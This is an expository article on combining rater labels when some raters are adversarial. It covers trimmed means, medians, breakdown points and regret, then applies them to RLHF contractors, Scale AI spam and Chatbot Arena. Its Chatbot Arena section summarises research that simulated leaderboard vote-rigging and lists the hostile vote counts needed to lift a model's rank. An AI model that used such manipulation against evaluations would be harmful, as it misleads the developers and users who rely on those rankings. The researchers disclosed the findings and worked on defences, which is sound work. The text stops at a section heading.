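# Combining labels from raters when an unknown share of them is adversarial

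## Raters, corruption and the ways of combining labels

Label aggregation is the problem of combining several raters' judgments of one item into a single judgment. A diving competition does this with the marks of seven judges, and a chatbot company does it with the judgments of people it pays to say which of two answers is better. The literature also calls raters experts, workers, annotators or labelers, and some raters are models. An aggregation rule is a function that takes all the raters' reports on an item and returns one label, probability or score.

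The obvious way to combine labels is to average them. This works well when the raters are honest and their errors point in different directions, but badly when some raters click at random or want a particular result. Statisticians have studied more robust rules since about 1960, but most of the guarantees they have proved depend on an assumption about how much of the data is bad. As Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar point out in *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (2022), nobody knows this share in practice. If k of n raters are adversarial, the corruption level is γ = k/n.

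### Eleven scores and four rules

Suppose eleven honest raters score a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10. Their scores are 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9.

The mean is the sum of the reports divided by their number, here 77/11 = 7. The truncated mean, also called the trimmed mean, is the average after discarding the k′ lowest and the k′ highest reports, where k′ is the trimming number. With k′ = 1, this removes the 5 and the 9, and the other nine scores average 63/9 = 7. With k′ = 2, it also removes a 6 and an 8, and the remaining seven average 49/7 = 7. The median is the middle report, here the sixth, and it is also 7, so all three rules give the same result on this panel.

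Now suppose the rater who gave the 9 and one of the two who gave an 8 are hostile, and both report 0 to make the answer fail. The last column of the table shows a subtler attack, in which both report 5.

| Rule | All honest | Two hostile reports of 0 | Two hostile reports of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.00 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Truncated mean, k′ = 1 | 7.00 | 5.78 | 6.33 |
| Truncated mean, k′ = 2 | 7.00 | 6.43 | 6.43 |
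| Median | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

With k′ = 1 one of the zeros survives the trimming and drags the result down. With k′ = 2 both zeros go, and yet the result still falls by more than half a point. The zeros have used up the two places at the bottom, so the honest 5 and both honest 6s now stay in the average, while an honest 7 and the remaining 8 drop out at the top. Trimming limits the damage without undoing it. It also makes exaggeration pointless: with k′ = 2, two reports of 5 do exactly as much harm as two reports of 0. (With k′ = 1 the reports of 5 even leave the truncated mean slightly below the plain mean.)

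If the trimming number k′ is at least the number of hostile raters, every report that survives trimming lies between two honest reports. For any hostile report that survives, at least k′ discarded reports lie at or below it. Counting the report itself, that makes at least k′ + 1 reports, and at most k′ of them can be hostile, so at least one is honest. The same argument works from above. The combined result therefore stays within the range of the honest reports, although hostile raters can still shift it within that range.

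The four rules also apply to yes-or-no labels if yes counts as 1 and no as 0. The mean is then the share of raters who said yes, and the median of an odd panel is the majority vote. If seven of eleven raters say yes, the mean is 0.64, the truncated mean with k′ = 2 is 5/7, or 0.71, and the majority vote is 1. Trimming moves the result towards the majority vote. At k′ = 5 only one report is left, so the truncated mean equals the median.

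### How many bad reports a rule can survive

The usual measure of robustness is the breakdown point, which Frank Hampel introduced in his 1968 doctoral thesis. Park, Kim and Wang (2019), in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators*, define it as the largest share of reports that an adversary can replace without being able to move the result arbitrarily far. Applying this definition here means ignoring the scale's limits of 0 and 10. A single rater can then move the mean arbitrarily far by reporting an extreme enough number, so the mean's breakdown point is zero. The truncated mean tolerates up to k′ such reports, so its breakdown point is k′/n. *The Trimmed Mean in Non-parametric Regression Function Estimation* (2019) has the same value for a trimmed mean used in curve fitting. For the median, Park and colleagues derive ⌊(n − 1)/2⌋/n, where the brackets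 mean rounding down. With eleven raters, the breakdown point is 0 for the mean, 1/11 or 2/11 for the truncated mean with k′ = 1 or 2, and 5/11 for the median.

Some papers instead define the breakdown point as the smallest share of corrupted raters that ruins the rule. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* uses this convention, which gives the mean a breakdown point of 1/n and the truncated mean one of (k′ + 1)/n. The two conventions differ by one rater, which matters on a panel of five but hardly at all on a panel of a thousand.

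No sensible rule can withstand an adversarial majority. Suppose five raters say 7 and six say 2. Either group could be the honest one, so a rule that withstood six liars out of eleven would have to return a result near both 7 and 2. This limit doesn't apply to rules such as "always answer 7", whose result no adversary can change. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) excludes such rules by considering only equivariant ones, under which adding a constant to every report adds the same constant to the result. The best possible breakdown point for equivariant rules is one half, and the median reaches it.

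The concept needs some care on a scale with two ends, because no result can be arbitrarily wrong. *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (2021) mentions one repair, which is to call a rule broken when its result sits at the boundary of the permitted range, and adds that statisticians have disputed whether this should count. For the eleven raters, this repair reverses the ranking of the rules. Forcing the median to 0 takes six reports of 0, while the truncated mean takes nine (k′ = 2) or ten (k′ = 1) and the mean takes all eleven. It is more useful to ask how far a given number of hostile raters can move the result. One rater can move the mean by at most 10/11 of a point. A third report of 0, from the other rater who had given an 8, lowers the truncated mean with k′ = 2 from 6.43 to 5.43 and the median from 7 to 6.

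### From the shape of the Earth to ice dance

Trimming is much older than this theory. In 1755 Roger Boscovich and Christopher Maire had ten estimates of a quantity describing the Earth's shape, one of them negative, which was impossible if the Earth was an ellipsoid. According to the statistics magazine Significance, they saw that dropping only the negative value would bias the result, so they proposed dropping the highest value too and averaging the other eight.

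Modern work on the subject began with John Tukey in 1960 and Peter Huber in 1964. Tukey showed that a little contamination can spoil the mean, which is the most precise of the four rules on clean bell-curve data. In his example, a small share of the measurements comes from a wider bell curve. *Robust Estimation*, a survey of the field, reports that when this share is 10%, the efficiency of the mean falls to about 70%, meaning that the best available method would need only about 70% as much data for the same precision. A truncated mean that discards 6% of the data stays above roughly 95% efficiency over the whole range that the survey considers. Light trimming therefore protects against accidental errors of this kind with little loss of precision, but Tukey's example does not cover deliberate ones.

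Sports bodies adopted trimming to guard against bias. After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, figure skating replaced its scoring system. The ISU, the sport's international federation, now seats up to nine judges, drops the highest and lowest marks for each element and averages the rest, so k′ = 1. The diving rules in Swiss Aquatics' *Competition Regulations* (2024) trim more marks. The secretaries cancel the two highest and two lowest marks when there are seven judges, and one at each end when there are five. In terms of the breakdown point, skating can tolerate one bad judge in nine and diving two in seven.

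In the Olympic ice dance final of February 2026, the French judge put the French couple nearly eight points ahead of the American couple in the free dance, and the Americans would have won gold without her scores, according to AP's *ISU defends Olympic ice dance scoring after French judge's margin swings gold* (2026). They lost by 1.43 points overall, although five of the nine judges had preferred them, as CBS News reported in *Madison Chock says ice dance judges should "be vetted and reviewed"* (2026). The ISU stood by the result and called a range of scores normal. Slate's *The Ice Dancing Judging Scandal That Has American Fans Furious* (2026) explains that an outlying low mark can matter even though skating's rule trims it, because an ordinary low mark that would otherwise have been dropped then stays in the average. The same effect pulled the eleven raters down to 6.43. A majority vote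 on the free dance would have put the Americans first, so the choice of rule can decide a medal even if every judge was sincere.

### Careless, strategic and adversarial raters

From the marks alone it is hard to tell what kind of rater produced them, and the kinds call for different remedies.

Careless raters make errors that are unrelated to the result. Suppose the two unreliable members of the panel of eleven pick whole numbers from 0 to 10 at random. Random scores centre on 5 and honest ones on 7, so the panel's mean is biased down to about 6.64 on average. But careless raters do not coordinate, and a small share of them rarely changes which of two answers scores higher.

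Strategic raters respond to incentives and pursue their own aims, such as earning pay for little work or helping a favourite win. Suppose one of the raters thinks the answer deserves a 7 but wants the panel to score it higher. Reporting 10 raises the mean from 7 to 7.27 but leaves the median at 7, so the lie gains nothing if the panel uses the median. Payment schemes and well-chosen rules can make honest reporting the best strategy for such raters.

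Adversarial raters may report anything, including whatever does the most harm, and no payment will make them report honestly. *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) gives the example of a panel of five judges, some of whom have taken bribes from someone who may want the score raised or lowered. In the paper's model, the adversaries know the true answer, see every honest report before choosing their own, and collude.

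Few real raters are so well informed. Theorists assume the worst kind anyway, mostly because a guarantee that holds whatever the bad raters do also covers careless and strategic ones, so nobody has to model how unreliable people behave. The alternative is to average a rule's performance over a set of plausible behaviours, but Guo and Kong object that the result then depends on which behaviours are in the set. Assuming the worst can make a rule too cautious. A rule built for two colluding saboteurs discards four reports out of eleven, and if the two bad raters are merely tired, some of those reports would have been useful.

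### The contamination model

Statisticians usually describe the bad data by a share of ratings, where the examples so far fixed a number of raters. In Huber's contamination model each rating X comes from the honest distribution P with probability 1 − ε and from some other distribution Q with probability ε:

X ~ (1 − ε)P + εQ

Q can be any distribution. It may put all its weight on 0, or it may be almost identical to P. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, point out that no amount of data therefore reveals ε. If the bad ratings happen to follow the honest distribution, the data look clean whatever ε is. Adding raters does not remove the effect of contamination either. When the honest scores are normally distributed, the error of the median is of order 1/√n + ε, and a larger panel shrinks only the first term.

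A share of ε differs slightly from a fixed number of adversaries because the number of bad ratings varies from panel to panel. If ε is 2/11, panels of eleven will contain two bad ratings on average, but about 32% of them will contain three or more, and on those panels a truncated mean with k′ = 2 trims too little. In Huber's original version, the bad ratings also arise independently of the good ones. Jain and colleagues allow a harsher version, in which the adversary looks at the genuine data first. This is closer to the colluding judges of Guo and Kong.

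### Two meanings of regret

Worst-case expected loss, where loss is the distance between a rule's output and the truth, is a natural measure for comparing rules, but it is useless because no rule can beat one that ignores the raters. Suppose that the question is yes-or-no, both answers are equally likely, and the honest raters know nothing and toss coins. Every rule then has an expected loss of at least one half. A rule that always answers "50%" has a loss of exactly one half in every case, so no rule has a lower worst-case expected loss.

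Regret repairs this by subtracting the loss that was unavoidable. The benchmark is an imaginary aggregator that sees only the honest reports and knows the information structure, which is the joint distribution of the true answer and the honest raters' signals, including how their errors are correlated. The worst-case regret of a rule is the largest possible value of

(expected loss of the rule on all reports) − (expected loss of the benchmark on the honest reports)

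over all information structures and all strategies of the adversaries. Where the honest raters toss coins, the benchmark does no better than a coin toss either, and the "50%" rule has no regret. Now let nine honest raters always know the answer while two hostile ones always report the opposite. The benchmark loses nothing. The "50%" rule loses 0.5, the mean loses 2/11 or 0.18, and the truncated mean with k′ = 2 loses nothing. These are single cases, and worst-case regret asks for the case that is least favourable to each rule. It is by this measure that Guo and Kong prove the truncated mean optimal for one kind of yes-or-no question.

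Cumulative regret is a different measure, used when a learner makes a choice and gets feedback in every round. It is the total loss over all rounds compared with always making the best choice. A learner who picks the worse of two answers in 20 rounds out of 100, losing 0.3 each time, has a cumulative regret of 6. If that total grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average loss per round approaches zero. Worst-case regret on a single question doesn't shrink in this way, because there are no later rounds in which to learn.

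### How human labels train AI systems

The best-known use of rater judgments in AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers start with a language model already trained on a large body of text and examples of good answers. They show raters two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better, since comparing answers is easier than writing an ideal one. They then use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives each answer a numerical score. The standard assumption is that a rater prefers answer A, with score r_A, to answer B, with score r_B, with probability σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so equal scores mean even odds. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for changing it too much. The labels are combined by fitting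 the reward model, not by taking an explicit mean or median, so bad labels distort the fitted scores. If honest raters prefer A 90% of the time, the fitted gap between the scores is 2.2. If two raters in eleven always choose B and the rest are honest, A wins only 74% of the comparisons and the gap shrinks to 1.0. The standard model also treats all raters as interchangeable. Liu and colleagues note that real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring these differences can bias the reward model.

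## Paid raters and public voters whose reliability is unknown

AI companies get many of their human ratings from contractors, whom outside firms recruit by the thousand. Public voting sites are another large source. Since 2023 journalists and researchers have gathered much evidence that some contractors and voters rate carelessly or dishonestly, or could do so unnoticed. None of it gives a reliable estimate of γ.

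### Contractors on OpenAI projects

The most recent evidence is a report from the news site 404 Media, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), based on internal documents and interviews with three contractors who work on OpenAI projects. According to one document, some projects have more than 10,000 workers. The rules forbid contractors to use AI for the work, and two of the three said that people had been fired for doing so. One said that "tons" of people had been caught in a group of thousands, but the report gives no more precise figure.

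Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a company that hires people to train AI systems. Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule. It said it invests heavily in detection but did not say how many people it had removed. OpenAI gave no detailed reply, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*.

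A fourth contractor, who had trained models for several AI companies, said they sometimes chose answers at random without paying attention, and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. One saboteur would have little effect if hundreds of people rated the same item, but if only three did, the saboteur would decide the vote whenever the other two disagreed.

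Random labels do less damage than adversarial ones. In the reward-model example, the fitted gap between answers A and B is 2.2. If one label in ten is random, the gap falls to 1.82 and A wins 86% of the comparisons. If one label in ten is a deliberate vote for B, the gap falls to 1.45 and A wins 81%.

The effect of AI use is harder to predict. A rater who copies a good chatbot's verdict may label quite accurately. But if four members of a panel of eleven consult the same chatbot, they repeat its mistakes, and the panel no longer provides eleven independent opinions. Even a complete count of people dismissed for using AI therefore does not measure the number of adversarial raters.

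### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

The data-labelling company Scale AI had a similar but larger problem. Sam Blum of Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about its work from March 2023 to April 2024 on Google's AI systems. Techmeme's *Internal docs* summarises his article as describing a flood of "spammy behavior" from unqualified contractors.

Landymore reports in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* that the project called for experts in the relevant fields but, according to the documents, often received gibberish, false information and text that contributors had generated with GPT. A former manager who reviewed the work told Inc. that clients asked for people with certain degrees but nobody verified the degrees, and that there were too few staff to track down the spammers. Some spammers Scale caught came back.

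The manager recalled that Scale had once "dumped 800 spammers" into the manager's team. This is the only figure in the account, which doesn't give the size of the team or of the whole workforce, so the share of raters who were spammers can't be calculated.

Scale's spokesperson called the article inaccurate and said the company had safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything went to customers. Both accounts can be true, because the documents are about what contributors submitted and the denial is about what Google received. The share of bad labels can differ greatly between the two. If a quarter of all submissions were spam and the filters caught 90% of it, spam would make up about 3% of what the customer received. Neither side has published the numbers needed to work out how much spam reached Google.

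### Public votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, using the same logistic formula as reward models, and ranks the models by score. A high rank is good advertising, so some voters have a motive to cheat.

Two teams estimated in 2025 how many hostile votes it would take to change the ranking. Both ran simulations on a record of about 1.7 million past votes and left the live site alone. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, put the cost at roughly a thousand votes for a small change and a few thousand for a larger one. Their simulations include these three cases:

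| Simulated change of rank | Hostile votes | As a share of 1.7 million votes | Relative to the model's own past votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 0.04% | 3.5% |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 0.18% | 6.6% |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 0.02% | 15.6% |

The last two columns differ so much because the record covers more than a hundred models, and the attacker only has to outweigh the votes on one of them. Corrupted votes that are a negligible share of the whole record can be a substantial share of the votes on that model.

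*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) found that hundreds of votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. The gap between this estimate and that of Huang and colleagues is larger than it looks, because the two teams count votes differently. Huang and colleagues count a vote only if the attacker's chosen model was one of the pair, while Min and colleagues count every comparison the attacker takes part in. By Min and colleagues' method, the attacker in Huang and colleagues' study needed about 45,000 comparisons to move a model from second place to first.

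The larger gains in the second study also required far more than hundreds of votes. Under idealised conditions, 20,000 hostile votes, or 1.2% of the votes on record, lifted the test models by about ten places on average. In a smaller simulation with 25 models and more realistic conditions, the average gain was three to five places. When Min and colleagues added 100,000 honest votes, the gain shrank by only about one place.

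Both teams reported the problem to the site's operator in 2024, and Huang and colleagues worked with the operator on defences. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast users could vote and a system for detecting malicious users, and it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA. Huang and colleagues also propose a statistical test that compares each user's votes with the normal pattern. They say such measures make an attack much more expensive but cannot stop an attacker with enough resources.

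Min and colleagues tried a filter that discards any vote contradicting the two models' past record against each other. Even at the filter's strictest setting, the most effective attackers they tested gained six or seven places. The filter also discards honest votes for an underdog, including a model whose past score was too low.

The operator stated in a note printed in the first study that it was not aware of any attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. This is weak evidence that there were none, because both studies found that a careful attacker can look like an ordinary voter. The studies show what hostile voters could do, but neither estimates how many there are.

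### More votes, but not for every model

The vote record has grown since then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 3 million votes, and Mehr News' *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* reported that the text leaderboard was based on over 7.9 million votes for 394 models by August 21, 2026.

New models still start with no votes, however. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon went straight to first place in mid-November 2026, with 4,273 votes and a four-point lead. A lead of that size means the model would win about 50.6% of its comparisons with the runner-up. About 50 extra defeats against opponents of similar strength would cancel it. The leaderboard publishes error margins, in this case ten points for the leader and five for the runner-up, and anyone who reads them will treat the two models as tied.

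Later research examined how much a ranking depends on a few votes, whoever cast them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, by a team from MIT and IBM Research, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top model. In one set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two was enough, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. In those two votes, which may have been sincere, a leading version of GPT-4 had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

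Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that reversing three of the 57,477 votes in the same set, a corruption level of 0.005%, also changed the winner, as did adding nine votes. Thirty random changes barely moved the overall ranking. When the researchers required the overtaking model to lead by more than the margins of error, they needed 13 times as many changes on average. In a close contest at the top, then, which votes are bad matters more than how many.

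MT-Bench was less fragile, because the MIT and IBM researchers had to remove 92 of its 3,355 judgments, or 2.7%, to change the top-ranked model. They credit its design, which uses 80 carefully built questions and expert raters, although a clear gap between the two best models would also make the ranking harder to change.

### Why nobody can measure the share

The simplest estimate of γ is the number of raters a company has removed, divided by the number it employs. If every removal was justified, this is a lower bound, because it leaves out the cheats nobody caught.

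New Scientist interviews, summarised in HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, suggest that the bound may be far too low. A worker identified as Alice said that only the most careless get caught. Another, Bob, broke the rules by using AI before he was promoted to a job that included catching others who did. His employer took screenshots of workers' computers at random moments, and some people gave themselves away by leaving a chatbot open or by how they had named their folders.

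Automatic detectors do not solve the problem. Cox quotes instructions that forbid reviewers on OpenAI projects from using them because they "are not reliable", while Scale's supervisors were advised to use one. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) compares several methods by their AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen cheat as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest worker. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. Against simulated cheats who used GPT-3.5, the best method scored 0.90 on labels for hatefulness, 0.83 on offensiveness and 0.78 on toxicity.

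A method with an AUC of 0.78 is not much use for counting cheats. Suppose the suspicion scores of cheats and honest workers follow bell curves of equal width, and the company sets the threshold so that it wrongly flags 5% of honest workers. The method then catches about 29% of the cheats. Among 1,000 workers of whom 100 cheat, it flags about 29 cheats and 45 honest people.

In principle a company could correct for these errors. If the detector catches a share s of the cheats and wrongly flags a share f of the honest workers, the share q that it flags is

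q = γs + (1 − γ)f, so γ = (q − f)/(s − f)

In the example, q is 7.4%, and with s = 29% and f = 5% the formula returns the correct γ of 10%. But to know s, the company needs a representative sample of cheats, including those who take care to look honest. If the detector catches only 15% of cheats, the same 74 flags imply that 24% of the workers cheat. If it flags 7.4% of honest workers, the 74 flags are consistent with no cheating.

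The question can't be answered from the labels alone either. Suppose answer A wins 81% of its comparisons with B. If honest raters prefer A 90% of the time, this happens when 10% of the labels are hostile votes for B or when 22.5% are random. It also happens if every rater is honest and 19% of them prefer B. The total is the same in all three cases, but a rater's pattern of labels across many items may distinguish them.

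An outsider also can't estimate the share of adversarial raters by counting labels that look wrong, because honest people can disagree about which answer is better. Surge AI, which sells human ratings and so has an interest in the result, reviewed 500 votes from the Arena leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters reward confident formatting over accuracy. If so, many of the votes it disagreed with were sincere.

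Even a correct estimate of γ would soon go out of date. Alice blamed low pay and short contracts for the cheating, and Bob said that managers' attitudes ranged from mild tolerance to an outright ban. Equity Mates' *The people paid to train AI are outsourcing their work to AI* reports the closest thing to a published estimate, a 2023 study of gig workers that put the share of the work done by AI at between 33% and 46%. That study measured AI use, not bad labelling, and chatbots, pay and rules have changed since, so it would be a poor guide to γ on a well-paid project in 2026, or even on another project in 2023.

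### Five per cent of raters, twenty per cent of labels

Any figure for the share is also ambiguous, because it could mean the share of bad raters or the share of bad reports. These are equal when each member of a panel gives one report on one item, but they can differ widely in a large dataset because some people label much more than others.

Suppose 1,000 raters produce 100,000 labels, and 50 of the raters are bad. If each bad rater submits 400 labels, together they supply 20,000. The 950 honest raters supply the other 80,000, or about 84 each. So 5% of the raters account for 20% of the labels. In general, if a bad rater submits m times as many labels as an honest one, the share of bad labels is

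ε = γm / (γm + 1 − γ)

Here the ratio m is 4.75. A ratio of this size is plausible where pay depends on output, because clicking at random takes less time than reading two answers. Reviewers on the OpenAI projects treat unusually fast work as a sign of AI use.

The difference between the share of bad raters and the share of bad labels matters when choosing the trimming number. Suppose a company builds panels of eleven by drawing labels at random from this dataset, and combines them by a truncated mean with k′ = 2. If 5% of the labels were bad, only about 1.5% of the panels would contain three or more bad ones. At the actual share of 20%, about 38% would. A company that knew the exact share of bad raters, but used it as the share of bad labels, would therefore trim too little on more than a third of its panels.

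Limiting how much one person may submit brings the adversarial share of labels closer to the adversarial share of raters. These limits work less well if one person can open several accounts, which also makes the number of raters uncertain. Bad labels may also cluster. If the 20,000 bad labels all fall on the same quarter of the items, 80% of the labels on those items are bad, and neither a truncated mean nor a median can recover the correct values.

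## One yes-or-no question with a known number of adversaries

Guo and Kong found that when the number of adversaries is known, the best rule for combining raters' answers to a single yes-or-no question is the truncated mean with k′ equal to that number. They allow the honest raters' errors to be correlated in any way. When there are few adversaries, most of the regret in their formula comes from this unknown correlation, so we start with panels that have no adversaries.

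### Honest raters with an unknown correlation

*Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2017) introduced the idea of judging a rule for merging forecasts by its worst-case regret. In its setting, two honest experts each report the probability of an event, and a person has to merge the two forecasts without knowing the information structure. The loss is the squared distance between the merged forecast and the truth. Suppose two fair coins decide the outcome, and the event happens if they land differently. Each expert sees one coin, which doesn't help predict the outcome, so both always report 50%. Somebody who saw both coins would know the outcome and have no loss, while a person with only the two forecasts can do no better than repeat the 50%, at a loss of 1/4. Every rule therefore has a regret of at least 1/4, and ignoring the experts and always forecasting 50%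 does no worse.

Doing better requires restricting the information structure. If one expert knows everything the other knows and possibly more, the lowest achievable regret is (5√5 − 11)/8, or about 0.0225. If the two experts' evidence is independent given the true outcome, no rule can beat that figure either, and a simple scheme in the same paper reaches 0.0260. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Chen, Peng and Tang, 2026) gets just below 0.0226 with an explicit formula that combines the experts' log-odds. With many independent experts, the regret climbs back towards 1/4, because the person merging the forecasts doesn't know how likely the event was to begin with.

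Guo and Kong build on a different restriction. All raters answer yes or no and are equally accurate, and only the correlation between their errors is unknown. Three numbers describe such a panel: the prior probability μ that the true answer is yes, the probability a that an honest rater says yes when the answer is yes, and the probability b that an honest rater says yes when the answer is no. The single-rater error is then

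e = μ(1 − a) + (1 − μ)b

With μ = 0.5, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, for example, e is 0.2.

If the raters may all have copied one another, a hundred of them could be no more informative than one. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) showed in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* that with two possible truths and two possible actions, the best guaranteed payoff comes from using a single source and ignoring the rest. Regret needs a separate argument, because copying also makes the benchmark worse. For equally accurate raters, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues prove in *A Random Dictator Is All You Need* that the only rule with the lowest worst-case regret is the random dictator, which picks one rater at random and adopts that rater's answer. This holds if b is at least 1/n and a is at most 1 − 1/n, and the regret is exactly e. In the example, any panel of five or more raters meets the condition,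 and the regret is 0.2 regardless of the panel's size. If the output may be a probability, the plain mean works equally well, because the share of raters who said yes is also the chance that a random rater said yes.

This result is surprising because the majority vote looks much more sensible, but a majority can fail by one vote. Take 100 raters who are barely better than chance, with a = 0.51 and b = 0.49. Suppose that when the answer is yes, either 49 of them say yes (with probability 49/51) or all 100 do. When the answer is no, either 51 say yes (with probability 49/51) or none does. These numbers give every rater this accuracy. The majority is wrong 96% of the time and the random dictator 49% of the time, while somebody who knew the pattern would never be wrong.

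On very small panels the best rule is more complicated. Suppose two raters have a = 0.6 and b = 0.1, and both answers are equally likely. When the raters disagree, the best rule under Arieli and colleagues' two-rater formula is to answer yes with probability 0.8, while the random dictator would do so with probability 0.5. The formula gives more weight to a yes because a false yes is rarer than a false no on this panel.

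Such conspiracies of error may not be realistic. Huang, Xia and Kong (2026), in *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response*, assume instead that the raters' evidence is independent given the truth, and that raters answer with some randomness, choosing an option more often the better it looks to them. They prove that the majority vote then has the lowest worst-case regret, as long as the raters are random enough. Randomness can even help. In their example, perfectly rational advisers always say "sell", whether the outlook is slightly bad or terrible, so a team of them is no more useful than one. Noisier advisers sometimes say "buy" when the outlook is only slightly bad, so the number who do so helps indicate how bad it is. The case for the random dictator, and for its truncated version below, therefore depends heavily on allowing the raters' evidence to be correlated in any way.

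### Adding k adversaries

Guo and Kong keep this set-up and replace k of the n raters with the all-knowing, colluding adversaries described earlier. Since every report is a yes or a no, all they can choose is how many of their k votes are yes. The person combining the labels sees only x, the total number of yes votes, and the output f(x) lies between 0 and 1. Write ω for the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no), θ for the information structure, σ for the adversaries' strategy and x_T for the number of yes votes from honest raters. The lowest worst-case regret is

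R = min over f of max over θ and σ of { E|f(x) − ω| − E|opt_θ(x_T) − ω| }

where opt_θ is the benchmark's answer and the loss is absolute, not squared. This can be read as a game: one player picks the rule, and an opponent who knows the rule picks the correlation and the adversaries' votes.

The theorem is that the truncated mean with k′ = k wins this game when γ is not too large. For yes-or-no votes the truncated mean is

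- 0, if x is at most k
- (x − k)/(n − 2k), if x is between k and n − k
- 1, if x is at least n − k

and its worst-case regret is

R = (1 − γ)e / (1 − 2γ)

Guo and Kong state four upper limits on γ:

- a/(1 + a)
- (1 − b)/(2 − b)
- (μa − (1 − μ)b) / (μ + μa − (1 − μ)b)
- ((1 − μ)(1 − b) − μ(1 − a)) / ((1 − μ)(2 − b) − μ(1 − a))

They look forbidding but reduce to one. Let m be the smaller of μ and 1 − μ, which is the error of a person who ignores the raters and always gives the likelier answer. All four limits hold exactly when

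γ ≤ (m − e) / (2m − e)

This is the same as requiring that the regret in the formula be at most m. So the truncated mean is optimal as long as it has a better guarantee than not asking anyone.

If 10 of 100 raters are adversarial and μ = 0.5, a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the regret is 0.9 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.225, compared with 0.2 with no adversaries. The limit on γ is 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%, so the theorem covers up to 37 adversaries. The limit is higher when the raters are better. It is 44% if e is 0.1 and 17% if e is 0.4.

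The worst-case regret of the other rules on the same panel can be worked out in the same way:

| Adversaries among 100 raters | Truncated mean, k′ = k | Plain mean | Majority vote | Always "50%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.392 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.225 | 0.280 | 0.439 | 0.500 |
| 20 | 0.267 | 0.360 | 0.516 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.350 | 0.440 | 0.667 | 0.500 |

The first few adversaries raise the regret only slightly. The formula equals e + eγ/(1 − 2γ), so if 1% of the raters are adversarial, the regret rises by about 1%, from 0.200 to 0.202, compared with 0.208 for the plain mean. The majority vote, which had the highest breakdown point of the rules compared earlier, is the worst here, and with 20 adversaries its guarantee is weaker than that of ignoring the panel. The breakdown point is calculated on the assumption that the honest reports are good, while worst-case regret also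 covers panels on which half the honest raters are wrong together.

### Why no rule can do better

The proof constructs a case in which every rule has a regret of at least 0.225 and shows that the truncated mean's regret never exceeds 0.225.

For the bad case, the opponent needs a correlation between the 90 honest raters and a plan for the 10 adversaries. The only constraint on the correlation is the average. Arieli and Babichenko had proved in earlier work that any distribution of the number of yes votes is possible among equally accurate raters, as long as its mean is right. Here the mean must be 90 × 0.8 = 72 honest yes votes when the answer is yes, and 90 × 0.2 = 18 when it is no. The following pattern meets both requirements:

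| True answer | Probability, given that answer | Honest yes votes | Adversaries' yes votes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.775 | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Yes | 0.225 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| No | 0.775 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| No | 0.225 | 80 | 10 | 90 |

The honest raters cast 90 or 10 yes votes when the answer is yes, and 80 or 0 when it is no. The ten adversaries vote against the truth, so they add ten yes votes when the answer is no, turning 80 into 90 and 0 into 10. The person combining the labels then sees a total of 90 or 10 whichever answer is true. Even someone who knew this whole table could do no better than answer yes at 90 and no at 10, and would be wrong 22.5% of the time. The benchmark is never wrong because it uses only the honest votes, whose totals differ between the two answers. The regret of every rule in this case is therefore at least 0.225.

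For general n and k, the honest votes come to n − k or k when the answer is yes, and to n − 2k or 0 when it is no. The two misleading rows then have probabilities

(n − k)(1 − a)/(n − 2k) if the answer is yes, and (n − k)b/(n − 2k) if it is no.

Weighting them by μ and 1 − μ gives (n − k)e/(n − 2k), which is the regret in the theorem. (In the definition of this case in Guo and Kong's appendix, the adversaries vote yes when the honest count is 0 or n − k. The rest of the proof needs 0 or n − 2k, as in the table. The construction also has a gap when exactly a third of the raters are adversarial, because k and n − 2k then coincide and the benchmark can err too.)

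The limits on γ follow from this construction. The probabilities in the table must not be negative, "yes" must still be the better guess when the total is n − k, and "no" must still be the better guess when the total is k.

### Why the truncated mean never does worse

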